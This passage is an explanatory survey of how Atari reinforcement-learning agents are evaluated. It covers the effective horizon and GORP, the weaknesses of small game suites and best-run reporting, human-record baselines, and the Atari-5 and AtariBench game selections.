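O'Toole and colleagues also looked for properties of the games that favour one planner over another, starting with the number of actions. N-CPL beat an older planner with learned networks in 28 of the 33 games with ten or more actions, but in only 11 of the other 20. The number of actions depends partly on the experiment, though. Breakout needs only four, but some earlier tests made planners choose among all 18 joystick actions, which raises the number of three-step sequences from 64 to 5,832.

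Their second property was whether useful rewards were out of reach. To test this, they compared random play with a planner that looked one step ahead and judged each result by ten further steps of random play. If the planner did no better than random play over 50 steps, they classed the game as having sparse meaningful rewards. Skiing is in this group because it penalizes missed gates only at the bottom of the slope, whereas Pong is not, because one side or the other often scores within those ten steps.

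In the 12 games with sparse meaningful rewards, the best planner was a version of N-CPL that didn't discard familiar states. It won 74% of its comparisons with other planners, while N-CPL won 65%. Over all 53 games, N-CPL did better, winning 70% of its comparisons while the modified version won 61%. O'Toole and colleagues explain that a search that never stops at familiar states always follows at least one line of play for the full 100 steps, or 25 seconds. This gives it a better chance of finding a distant reward, but leaves fewer simulations for comparing nearby choices.

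Neither version scored more than a few points in Montezuma's Revenge or more than 153 in Private Eye. A planner that Junyent and colleagues published in 2021 scored 5,276 and 29,549, respectively. It plans first over a very coarse picture of the screen and then over the detailed moves. In these games, making each search step span more of the game seems to have mattered more than adding steps.

### The effective horizon

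*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures how deep a search has to go if random play is used to evaluate everything that follows. The test with one step of lookahead and ten of random play resembles this measure but is less exact.

The measure comes from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which works as follows:

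1. From the current position, GORP lists every possible sequence of k actions.
2. It plays each sequence and then continues at random until the end of the game. It does this m times per sequence.
3. It averages the points for each sequence and finds the best one.
4. It permanently adopts the first action of that sequence, moves on to the next position and starts again.

If a game has A actions and lasts T steps, GORP makes T decisions. For each of them it plays A^k sequences m times, and every playthrough takes T steps. The total is:

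T × A^k × m × T = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

The exponent combines the cost of searching deeper with the cost of playing more random games. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon, H, as its smallest possible value:

H = minimum over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of random continuations that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding a perfect policy with a search of depth k. If no number is enough, m_k is infinite.

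Suppose the courier can take one of two doors. The left door leads to two coins and the end of the game. The right door leads to three junctions in a row, each with one safe passage and one pit, and then to ten coins. The courier always has two actions to choose from, and the game lasts at most four steps.

| Search depth, k | Average score behind the right door | Random continuations needed, m | k + log₂ m |
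|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | No number is enough | Infinite |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

With k = 1, GORP opens the right door and then moves at random. It gets past all three junctions once in eight attempts, for an average of 1.25 coins. The left door is always worth two coins, so GORP tends to choose it however many times it repeats the test. With k = 2, GORP also tries both passages at the first junction. The safe passage averages 2.5 coins, which makes the right door look better, and three continuations are enough to give GORP an even chance of choosing that door.

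With k = 3, a single continuation succeeds half the time, which already meets the standard. The effective horizon of this game is therefore 3, and GORP needs 4² × 2³ = 128 steps. Searching all four steps of the game would remove any doubt but double that number.

The example also shows why k and H need separate columns in any table. The smallest depth at which accurate averages lead to the best policy is 2, but the search that takes the least computation has a depth of 3. In the figures for real games below, k is the first of these depths.

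### Random play as a guide

To calculate these numbers exactly, Laidlaw and colleagues had to find every state a player could reach and every move between them. They did this for 155 environments: 67 Atari openings, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. Each Atari opening had up to 100 million states but lasted only 10 to 200 steps. None of the environments contained randomness.

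In 104 of the 155, about two thirds, k was 1, so an agent that knew the exact value of every action under random play could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest value. This is surprising because random play is usually terrible. It works because the values only have to put the best action first, not predict how many points a good player would earn.

PPO found a perfect policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the 95 it solved, the rank correlation between T²A^H and the number of steps it needed was 0.81. The correlation between the steps DQN needed and the steps PPO needed was 0.77, so T²A^H predicted PPO's results about as well as another learning algorithm's results did. A rival measure that counted only the rewards within the search depth had a correlation of 0.69.

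The correlation leaves out the 60 environments that PPO failed to solve. But a single cut-off on the effective-horizon bound correctly separated solved from unsolved environments 86% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting success.

### The first ten seconds

Five of the eight games from the 2016 experiment have figures for 20 steps. Each step holds an action for 30 frames, or half a second, so these 20-step openings last ten seconds. The values of H and the step counts derived from them are upper bounds.

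| Game | Actions, A | k | Bound on H | Steps, T²A^H | PPO's score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 9 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.6 × 10⁵ | 400 | 400 |
| Breakout | 4 | 1 | 5.4 | 7.1 × 10⁵ | 4 | 4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 9 | 11 | 11 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 460 | 480 |
| Q-bert | 6 | 5 | 14.6 | 9.2 × 10¹³ | 675 | 675 |
| Amidar | 10 | 4 | 12 | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 68 | 109 |

The 2016 labels match this scale fairly well. Breakout needs only one step of lookahead, while Ms. Pac-Man, Q-bert and Amidar need between two and five and a half seconds. The exception is Crazy Climber, which is listed among the planning games but groups with Breakout on this scale. This result fits Crazy Climber's label in the exploration sorting better.

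The step counts are less reliable, because a huge count can mean either that a game is hard or only that the bound is loose. PPO solved the Q-bert opening within five million steps, while the bound for GORP is about 18 million times higher.

The definition also requires perfect play, which can exaggerate small shortcomings. In Ms. Pac-Man, PPO fell 20 points short of the best possible score and DQN fell 10 short, where each dot is worth 10 points. An agent that searched less than 11 steps deep could still play this opening very well. In Amidar, both PPO and DQN stopped at 68 points out of 109, and GORP did no better after 100 million steps. Amidar has the smaller k, but it gives better evidence that agents lose many points by failing to find the best plan.

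In Montezuma's Revenge, k is 1, as in Breakout, but PPO, DQN and GORP all scored zero on the opening. It lasts 15 steps of 24 frames, or six seconds, just long enough to earn the first 100 points. Random play occasionally reaches this reward, so the right moves have the highest exact values under random play, but k does not measure how hard those values are to estimate. With a bound of 8.2 and 18 actions, a one-step search could need 18^7.2, or about a billion, random continuations for each action.

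In the courier's row of twenty rooms, k would also be 1, because only the right door has any chance of leading to the prize. So k mostly reflects the need to look ahead, and m mostly reflects the difficulty of finding rewards. The effective horizon combines them into one number, which is useful for predicting training time but doesn't show which problem an agent faces.

### Breakout overtakes the planning games

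The ranking changes with longer openings. Laidlaw and colleagues could follow Breakout for up to 200 steps because it has few actions and relatively few states.

| Length of opening | k | Bound on H | PPO's score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (5 seconds) | 1 | 4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 steps (10 seconds) | 1 | 5.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 steps (15 seconds) | 4 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 50 steps (25 seconds) | 3 | 17.3 | 10 | 13 |
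| 70 steps (35 seconds) | 40 | 48.5 | 13 | 22 |
| 100 steps (50 seconds) | 74 | 87.0 | 14 | 44 |
| 200 steps (100 seconds) | 105 | 114.9 | 14 | 60 |

At 200 steps, Breakout has a k of 105, compared with 11 for Ms. Pac-Man. Frostbite, which Lake and colleagues chose as a test of long plans, has a k of 1. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Breakout requires the most looking ahead of the three games and Frostbite the least, the reverse of how they are usually labelled.

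The team measured only the first 10 steps of Frostbite because longer versions have too many states. Bailey needs at least 17 jumps to build the igloo, so the measured section ends long before the door appears. The best possible score in those 10 steps is 70 points, from seven landings on white ice, and PPO achieved it. The measurement therefore leaves out the part of Frostbite that was supposed to need a plan and covers only the part that gives frequent rewards.

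In Breakout, random play soon misses the ball, and the games in this test ended with the first lost life. The average random score was 0.18 points whether games could last 40 steps or 200. Random continuations therefore give almost no information about the bricks a competent player would hit later, so the search has to cover those moves itself. The Breakout result doesn't mean that a good player has to think 52 seconds ahead.

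A game's effective horizon depends on the policy used to play out the rest of the game when judging positions, so the same game can need deep search with one policy and very little with another. In 82 environments, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced random play with pretrained networks, which for Atari had learned to copy human players. They also started PPO from the same networks, and the recalculated effective horizon accurately predicted how PPO's training needs changed.

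The long steps may add to the problem in Breakout. With the round numbers used earlier, the paddle moves 90 pixels in half a second, so a player may have to aim several shots in advance to bring the ball back to a spot the paddle can reach. An agent with finer control could move under the ball. If this is what happened, Breakout tested planning instead of precision because of the half-second steps.

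### Chance, longer games and reusable skills

Laidlaw and colleagues used long steps to fit more of each game into a manageable number of states. They couldn't calculate the effective horizon for complete games, but they ran GORP on seven of them, with the usual action repeat of four and up to 30 minutes of play. GORP looked one step ahead before continuing at random. It outperformed both PPO and DQN in two games, and at least one of these algorithms in three more. This suggests that random play can be a useful guide in full-length games too, though agents again had one life and the games were deterministic.

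In a deterministic game, GORP can store its solution as a list of joystick moves, much as the Brute does. When a game contains randomness, an agent usually needs a network that can apply what it learned on one screen to similar screens. Laidlaw and colleagues left games with randomness to follow-up work and reported promising early results from it.

Transferring what it has learned can help an agent even in a deterministic game. For the first 30 steps of Pong, k is 6 and the bound on H is 14.9. The formula then gives 3.5 × 10¹⁴ steps, although the estimate in the paper's text is roughly 5 billion. In practice, GORP needed more than 80 million steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000.

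The team's explanation is that PPO and DQN learn how to hit the ball and then reuse that skill in every rally. GORP can't reuse the skill because it works out the best action separately at each step. An agent that has learned to return the ball doesn't need a deep search to find that returning the next one is also worthwhile.

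## What a handful of games can show about an agent

The effective horizon describes a game, so to learn about an agent, researchers still have to compare scores, often on a handful of games. The 2016 experiment used its eight games to support the claims that STRAWe beats an LSTM where planning matters and has no such advantage where reaction matters.

### One reactive game among eight

STRAWe's smallest gain over the LSTM came in Breakout, as Vezhnevets and colleagues had expected. If the labels were unrelated to the gains, each of the eight games would be equally likely to come last, so Breakout would do so by chance 12.5% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they call a result significant. With only eight games it can't fall below 12.5%, so no set of scores could have met that standard.

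Adding a second reactive game would have strengthened the evidence faster than adding more planning games. With only one reactive game, it takes 19 other games to bring the chance of it ranking last at random down to 5%. With two reactive games and six planning games, the chance that the reactive ones take the bottom two places is 1 in 28 (3.6%), and with four of each, the chance that the reactive ones take the bottom four is 1 in 70 (1.4%).

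The evidence that STRAWe beats the LSTM in the planning games is stronger than the evidence that plain STRAW does. STRAWe scored higher in all seven games, which would happen once in 128 times if each game were a coin toss. STRAW scored higher in five, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins 23% of the time. But counting wins gives a 4% lead in Hero the same weight as a nearly sixfold lead in Frostbite, and it doesn't show that planning caused either lead.

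A figure of 12.5% isn't evidence that the labels are wrong, either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) advises against pass-or-fail significance tests, partly because people misread a failed test as proof of no effect. It recommends reporting a range of plausible effect sizes instead.

### The best five of 200 runs

Averaging the best five of 200 runs favors methods with more variable scores as well as methods with higher mean scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows this effect for three hypothetical methods.

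| Method | Average run | Standard deviation | Expected average of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 1,460 |
| B | 1,000 | 400 | 1,920 |
| C | 800 | 400 | 1,720 |

C looks 18% better than A, even though a typical run of C is worse. The same effect could have helped STRAW, whose runs varied more training settings.

Scores are least reliable when compared between papers. Agarwal and colleagues studied agents that learn from only 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play. One of them, CURL, had seemed better than an older agent called DER, but CURL's published scores used the maximum over several evaluations. When the team scored DER the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published results.

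Even within a single training run, an agent's best score may not last. In Breakout with sticky actions, Machado and colleagues recorded an average of 75.1 points for DQN after 50 million frames, but 35.1 after 200 million. A paper that reports the peak score could therefore give the same agent about twice the score of a paper that reports the end of training.

Sharma and colleagues noted the best-five rule when they compared FiGAR with STRAW. FiGAR's win in Breakout is more convincing because the rule favoured STRAW. A simple remedy would be to choose the best settings first, then train agents again with those settings and new seeds, and report every new run.

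### When one game decides the average

In the preprint's results for the seven games other than Hero, STRAWe scored on average 1.90 times as much as the LSTM, or 1.16 times as much without Frostbite. In the conference results, which include Hero, the average ratio is 1.70 with Frostbite and 1.12 without it. The median ratio is 1.19 in the preprint and 1.10 in the conference version, so the 70% average improvement comes mostly from Frostbite.

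Human-normalised scores don't solve this problem, because a different game takes over. The next table summarises the conference scores on that scale.

| Summary of eight games | STRAWe | LSTM | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.14 | 3.93 | LSTM |
| Median | 1.48 | 0.98 | STRAWe |
| Interquartile mean | 1.47 | 1.04 | STRAWe |
| Average shortfall below human level | 0.08 | 0.24 | STRAWe |

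The LSTM has the best mean score, although it lost on seven of the eight games. Its Breakout score is 21.9 times the human level and makes up 70% of its total.

Agarwal and colleagues propose the interquartile mean as a remedy. It pools the normalised scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. An extreme game then has little influence, but the result still uses half the scores, far more than a median does. The published STRAW table gives only one average per game, so the figures above leave out the two lowest-scoring and two highest-scoring games.

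The interquartile mean discards Breakout, among other games, for both agents. It is a sensible way to judge which agent is generally better, but Breakout is the only game that could show whether STRAWe is worse at reacting. The average shortfall, which Agarwal and colleagues call the optimality gap, doesn't reflect the difference on Breakout either, because both agents score far above human level there.

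The same problem arises on the full suite. Agarwal and colleagues found two agents with normalised scores above 50 in James Bond. In a suite of 55 games, one score of 50 adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as raising every game from random play to human level. The agents' ranking also changed depending on how the scores were summarised. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), which tested ways of ranking agents from limited data, reports that two simple methods did worst on real Atari results, the reverse of their order on synthetic data. It also warns about combining scores across tasks.

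### Too few runs

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". With several seeds, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. DQN scored 35.1 points in Breakout, with a standard deviation of 22.6. With five runs, the standard error is 10.1, and a simple 95% interval runs from about 15 to 55 points. Student's t-distribution widens the interval to about 7 to 63, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

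Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap for results that cover several games:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To test the method, the team trained DER 200 times per game and checked how often intervals from small samples contained the value from all 200 runs. The intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three. Resampling three runs with replacement gives only ten different combinations per game, and none can include a score outside the range already seen. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as a default, but notes that it usually needs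 more data than Student's t to give a tight interval.

Small improvements take many runs to detect. Agarwal and colleagues compared an agent with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. With the median, they needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer with the interquartile mean.

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but always keeps the same games, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of games. If we drew samples of eight games with replacement from the eight in the STRAW table, 34% of the samples ((7/8)⁸) would leave out Frostbite, and the average ratio in those samples would be near 1.1. A narrow interval can therefore describe these eight games precisely without showing how the agent would do on others.

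### Choosing games and tuning on them

Vezhnevets and colleagues picked games they thought would suit their agent, then kept the settings that scored best on those games. Either step can make a method look more general than it is.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of games, using five seeds per game, and found that their ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another. Castro recommends tuning agents on some games and comparing them only on others, as Bellemare and colleagues did in 2012, though this practice has since become less common. Results on the games used for tuning can mislead. For example, the ranking of exploration bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge did not carry over to other games.

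Tuning on separate games prevents a researcher from fitting settings to the test games, but it doesn't make the test games representative, and it doesn't help if someone chooses them after seeing results. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde compared Rainbow with a modified version, but were able to run five seeds on only 14 games. They sensibly left out the five games they had used for tuning, but they favoured games where the first run had shown a large difference, which is partly luck.

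Researchers still choose games by hand. *MHWA* (2026) tests changes to its agent on Assault, Carnival, Centipede, Name This Game, Phoenix and Space Invaders, a subset meant to balance difficulty and the number of actions. All six are shooting games, so the tests could easily miss a change that helped only with routes through a maze. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) chooses seven games by hand and gives a reason for each. It includes Ms. Pac-Man for its unpredictable ghosts and Breakout for its smoothly rising score, so neither game serves the same purpose as in 2016. Stating the reasons is still an improvement, because readers can check whether each game has the property given for it.

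### Human records as a baseline

The usual human baseline makes some agents look stronger than they are. Toromanoff and colleagues replaced it with the best scores on the website Twin Galaxies as of July 2019. The table shows STRAWe's conference scores normalised by each baseline.

| Game | Usual human score | Human record | STRAWe, usual baseline | STRAWe, record baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
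| Crazy Climber | 35,829 | 219,900 | 527% | 64% |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 1,255% | 42% |
| Hero | 30,826 | 1,000,000 | 121% | 3.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 290,090 | 96% | 2.2% |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 454,830 | 188% | 1.8% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 104,159 | 107% | 1.8% |
| Alien | 7,128 | 251,916 | 43% | 1.2% |
| Q-bert | 13,455 | 2,400,000 | 175% | 1.0% |

The usual human score for Amidar is 1,719.5 points, not 7,127.7, which is the human score for Alien. Plain STRAW's 2,223 points in the preprint are therefore 129% of the human level, not 31%, and the LSTM's 1,392 points are 81%, not 19%. STRAW outscored the reference player on Amidar but was only about 2% of the way to the record.

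On the record baseline, Crazy Climber and Breakout differ greatly from the other six games, as they did in the effective-horizon figures for ten-second openings. The other six may demand more planning, but a small percentage of the record can also reflect a short game or a lack of endurance. Breakout's score stops at 864, while a player who survives in Frostbite can keep collecting points. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that many records took several hours, whereas researchers often stop an agent after five or 30 minutes.

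Without a time limit, the best agent tested had a median score of 3.1% of the record. Later agents closed much of the gap. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports results after a billion frames with sticky actions. Its agent scored 498,640 points in Frostbite, above the listed record, but 20,777 in Amidar, about a fifth of the record. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), no agent had averaged more than 80% of the human records, even though a single game could count for up to 200%.

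### Predicting 57 games from five

In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for the five games that best predict an agent's median score on all 57. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and converted each normalised score to a logarithm so that huge scores would not dominate. They fitted a linear regression for every possible set of five games, nearly four million sets, and kept the one with the smallest prediction error on algorithms left out of the fit.

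The winning games were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q-bert. If L is log₁₀(1 + normalised score in percent), the prediction is:

L(median) = 0.382 L(Battle Zone) + 0.311 L(Name This Game) + 0.124 L(Phoenix) + 0.081 L(Q-bert) + 0.068 L(Double Dunk)

Scores on the five games chosen in "Atari-5" account for 98.4% of the variation between algorithms in median score across the 57-game benchmark, with a typical error of about 10%. The seven games in DeepMind's first DQN paper account for 75.6%, less than the single game Name This Game does.

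Some of that accuracy could be luck, because there were so many sets to choose from. Aitchison and colleagues therefore tried the formula on four agents from a newer paper. The average error was 18.9%, nearly twice the earlier figure. But the predictions were all too low by a similar proportion, and measuring each agent relative to Rainbow reduced the error to 6.7%. One pair of agents changed places in the ranking. Atari-5 is thus a reasonable way to compare agents tested under the same conditions, but it is less good at estimating an absolute score.

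Atari-5 would have missed nearly everything of interest in the 2016 experiment, because it includes only one of the eight games in that table, Q-bert. If STRAWe and the LSTM had scored equally in the other four Atari-5 games, STRAWe's lead in Q-bert would have raised its predicted median by 0.7%. STRAWe also scored six times the LSTM's score in Frostbite, but this would not have affected the prediction. Aitchison and colleagues prove that any subset will give two agents the same score if they tie on all the chosen games, even when one is better on a game left out.

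The regression works because most improvements in published agents, such as longer training or a better network, raise scores in many games together. Suppose each new agent trains for longer and doubles the previous agent's score in both a shooting game and a maze game. The shooting score then predicts the maze score perfectly. If the next agent adds lookahead search and improves only in the maze, the predicted maze score will be too low because the shooting score doesn't reflect the gain from search.

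Across the published algorithms, scores in Alien and Ms. Pac-Man were more closely correlated than those of any other pair of games, yet STRAWe beat the LSTM by 61% in Ms. Pac-Man and by 9% in Alien. Aitchison and colleagues also acknowledge that Atari-5 poorly predicts scores in games that are hard to explore, and they advise researchers to test those games individually.

Their larger set, Atari-10, does include Frostbite and Amidar. STRAWe's lead in Frostbite alone would raise its predicted median on Atari-10 by 13%, but a reader who saw only the median could not tell whether the increase came from one game or from modest improvement in all of them. They also offer Assault, Yars' Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man as games for tuning. Anyone who wants to test planning with Ms. Pac-Man would have to replace it in the tuning set.

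### Which games tell models apart

A game is useless for comparing agents if they all score about the same. In AtariBench, Fu and colleagues checked each of their 20 games for this, using three criteria:

1. The best model beats random play by at least 0.8 standard deviations, and the difference is statistically significant.
2. The top quarter of the models beats the bottom quarter by at least 0.8 standard deviations.
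3. Scores differ significantly between models, and those differences account for at least 14% of all the variation between runs.

The team calls a game strongly separable if it meets at least two criteria and weakly separable if it meets only one. Eighteen games were strongly separable and two were weakly separable. For the two significance tests, the team corrected for testing 20 games at once.

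Even if all the models were equally good, a game would pass the comparison of top and bottom quarters about half the time by luck, if the team measured the gap against the spread of single runs. Each model has ten runs per game, so the standard deviation of the models' averages would be about 0.32 (1/√10) times that of single runs. The top quarter would lie about 1.25 of these smaller standard deviations above the middle and the bottom quarter as far below, a gap of 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.8 standard deviations of single runs. This matters little for a game that also passes a significance test, but a weakly separable game might have passed only this comparison.

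A game on which agents beat random play may still be a poor way to compare good agents. Hero would easily pass the first criterion in the 2016 experiment, because random play earns about 1,000 points and all four agents earned more than 35,000. But the best agent scored only 11% more than the worst, so the Hero scores were little help in judging which design was better.

Even when a game separates the models, their scores don't show which ability made the difference. Fu and colleagues list "route planning" as the main skill in Pac-Man and Q-bert, but a model could lose in either game because it misjudges where an enemy is. They accept that a game's score doesn't measure one skill alone, which is why they also asked the models direct questions about motion. Eleven of the 20 games are shooters, so an average rank across all of them mostly reflects aiming and dodging.

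### The case for small suites

The main argument for small suites is that they cost less. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that training Rainbow once on each of 57 games cost between $10,670 and $35,759 in cloud computing, depending on whether the provider could interrupt the work. For Agent57, the upper figure was $110,352. Five games cost less than a tenth as much as 57, and the savings can pay for more seeds. Training ten times on each of five games takes 50 runs, fewer than the 57 needed to train once on each game in the full suite.

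The 2016 experiment used few games but trained many agents. If the team ran its 200 experiments per method on each game, it trained 6,400 agents. That would have been enough to run each of the four methods 28 times on all 57 games, though with much less searching for good settings.

A small suite can also be better for diagnosing a particular skill, because averaging over 57 games dilutes an effect that appears in only three. Castro argues that researchers should analyse results game by game, asking where an improvement appears and whether the pattern matches earlier work. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) likewise aims to find the best agent for each game instead of the best overall.

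Testing an agent on a few games is most informative when researchers change one part of the agent and predict the result in advance. Hamrick and colleagues needed only Ms. Pac-Man to show that their agent used search mainly in training on that game, because they could remove the search without changing the rest of the agent. To show that search matters in planning games generally, they would have needed several planning games and several games of other kinds for comparison.

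The same approach could test the explanation of STRAW's results. Researchers could choose four planning games and four reactive ones, publish the list, and fix the training settings on other games. They could then train STRAW, a version of STRAW that always replans, and the LSTM ten times each on every game. The 2016 Breakout test lacked the always-replanning version. The experiment would take 240 training runs, plus the tuning. If commitment explains the 2016 results in both kinds of game, the always-replanning version should lose STRAW's advantage in the planning games and close the gap to the LSTM in the reactive ones.
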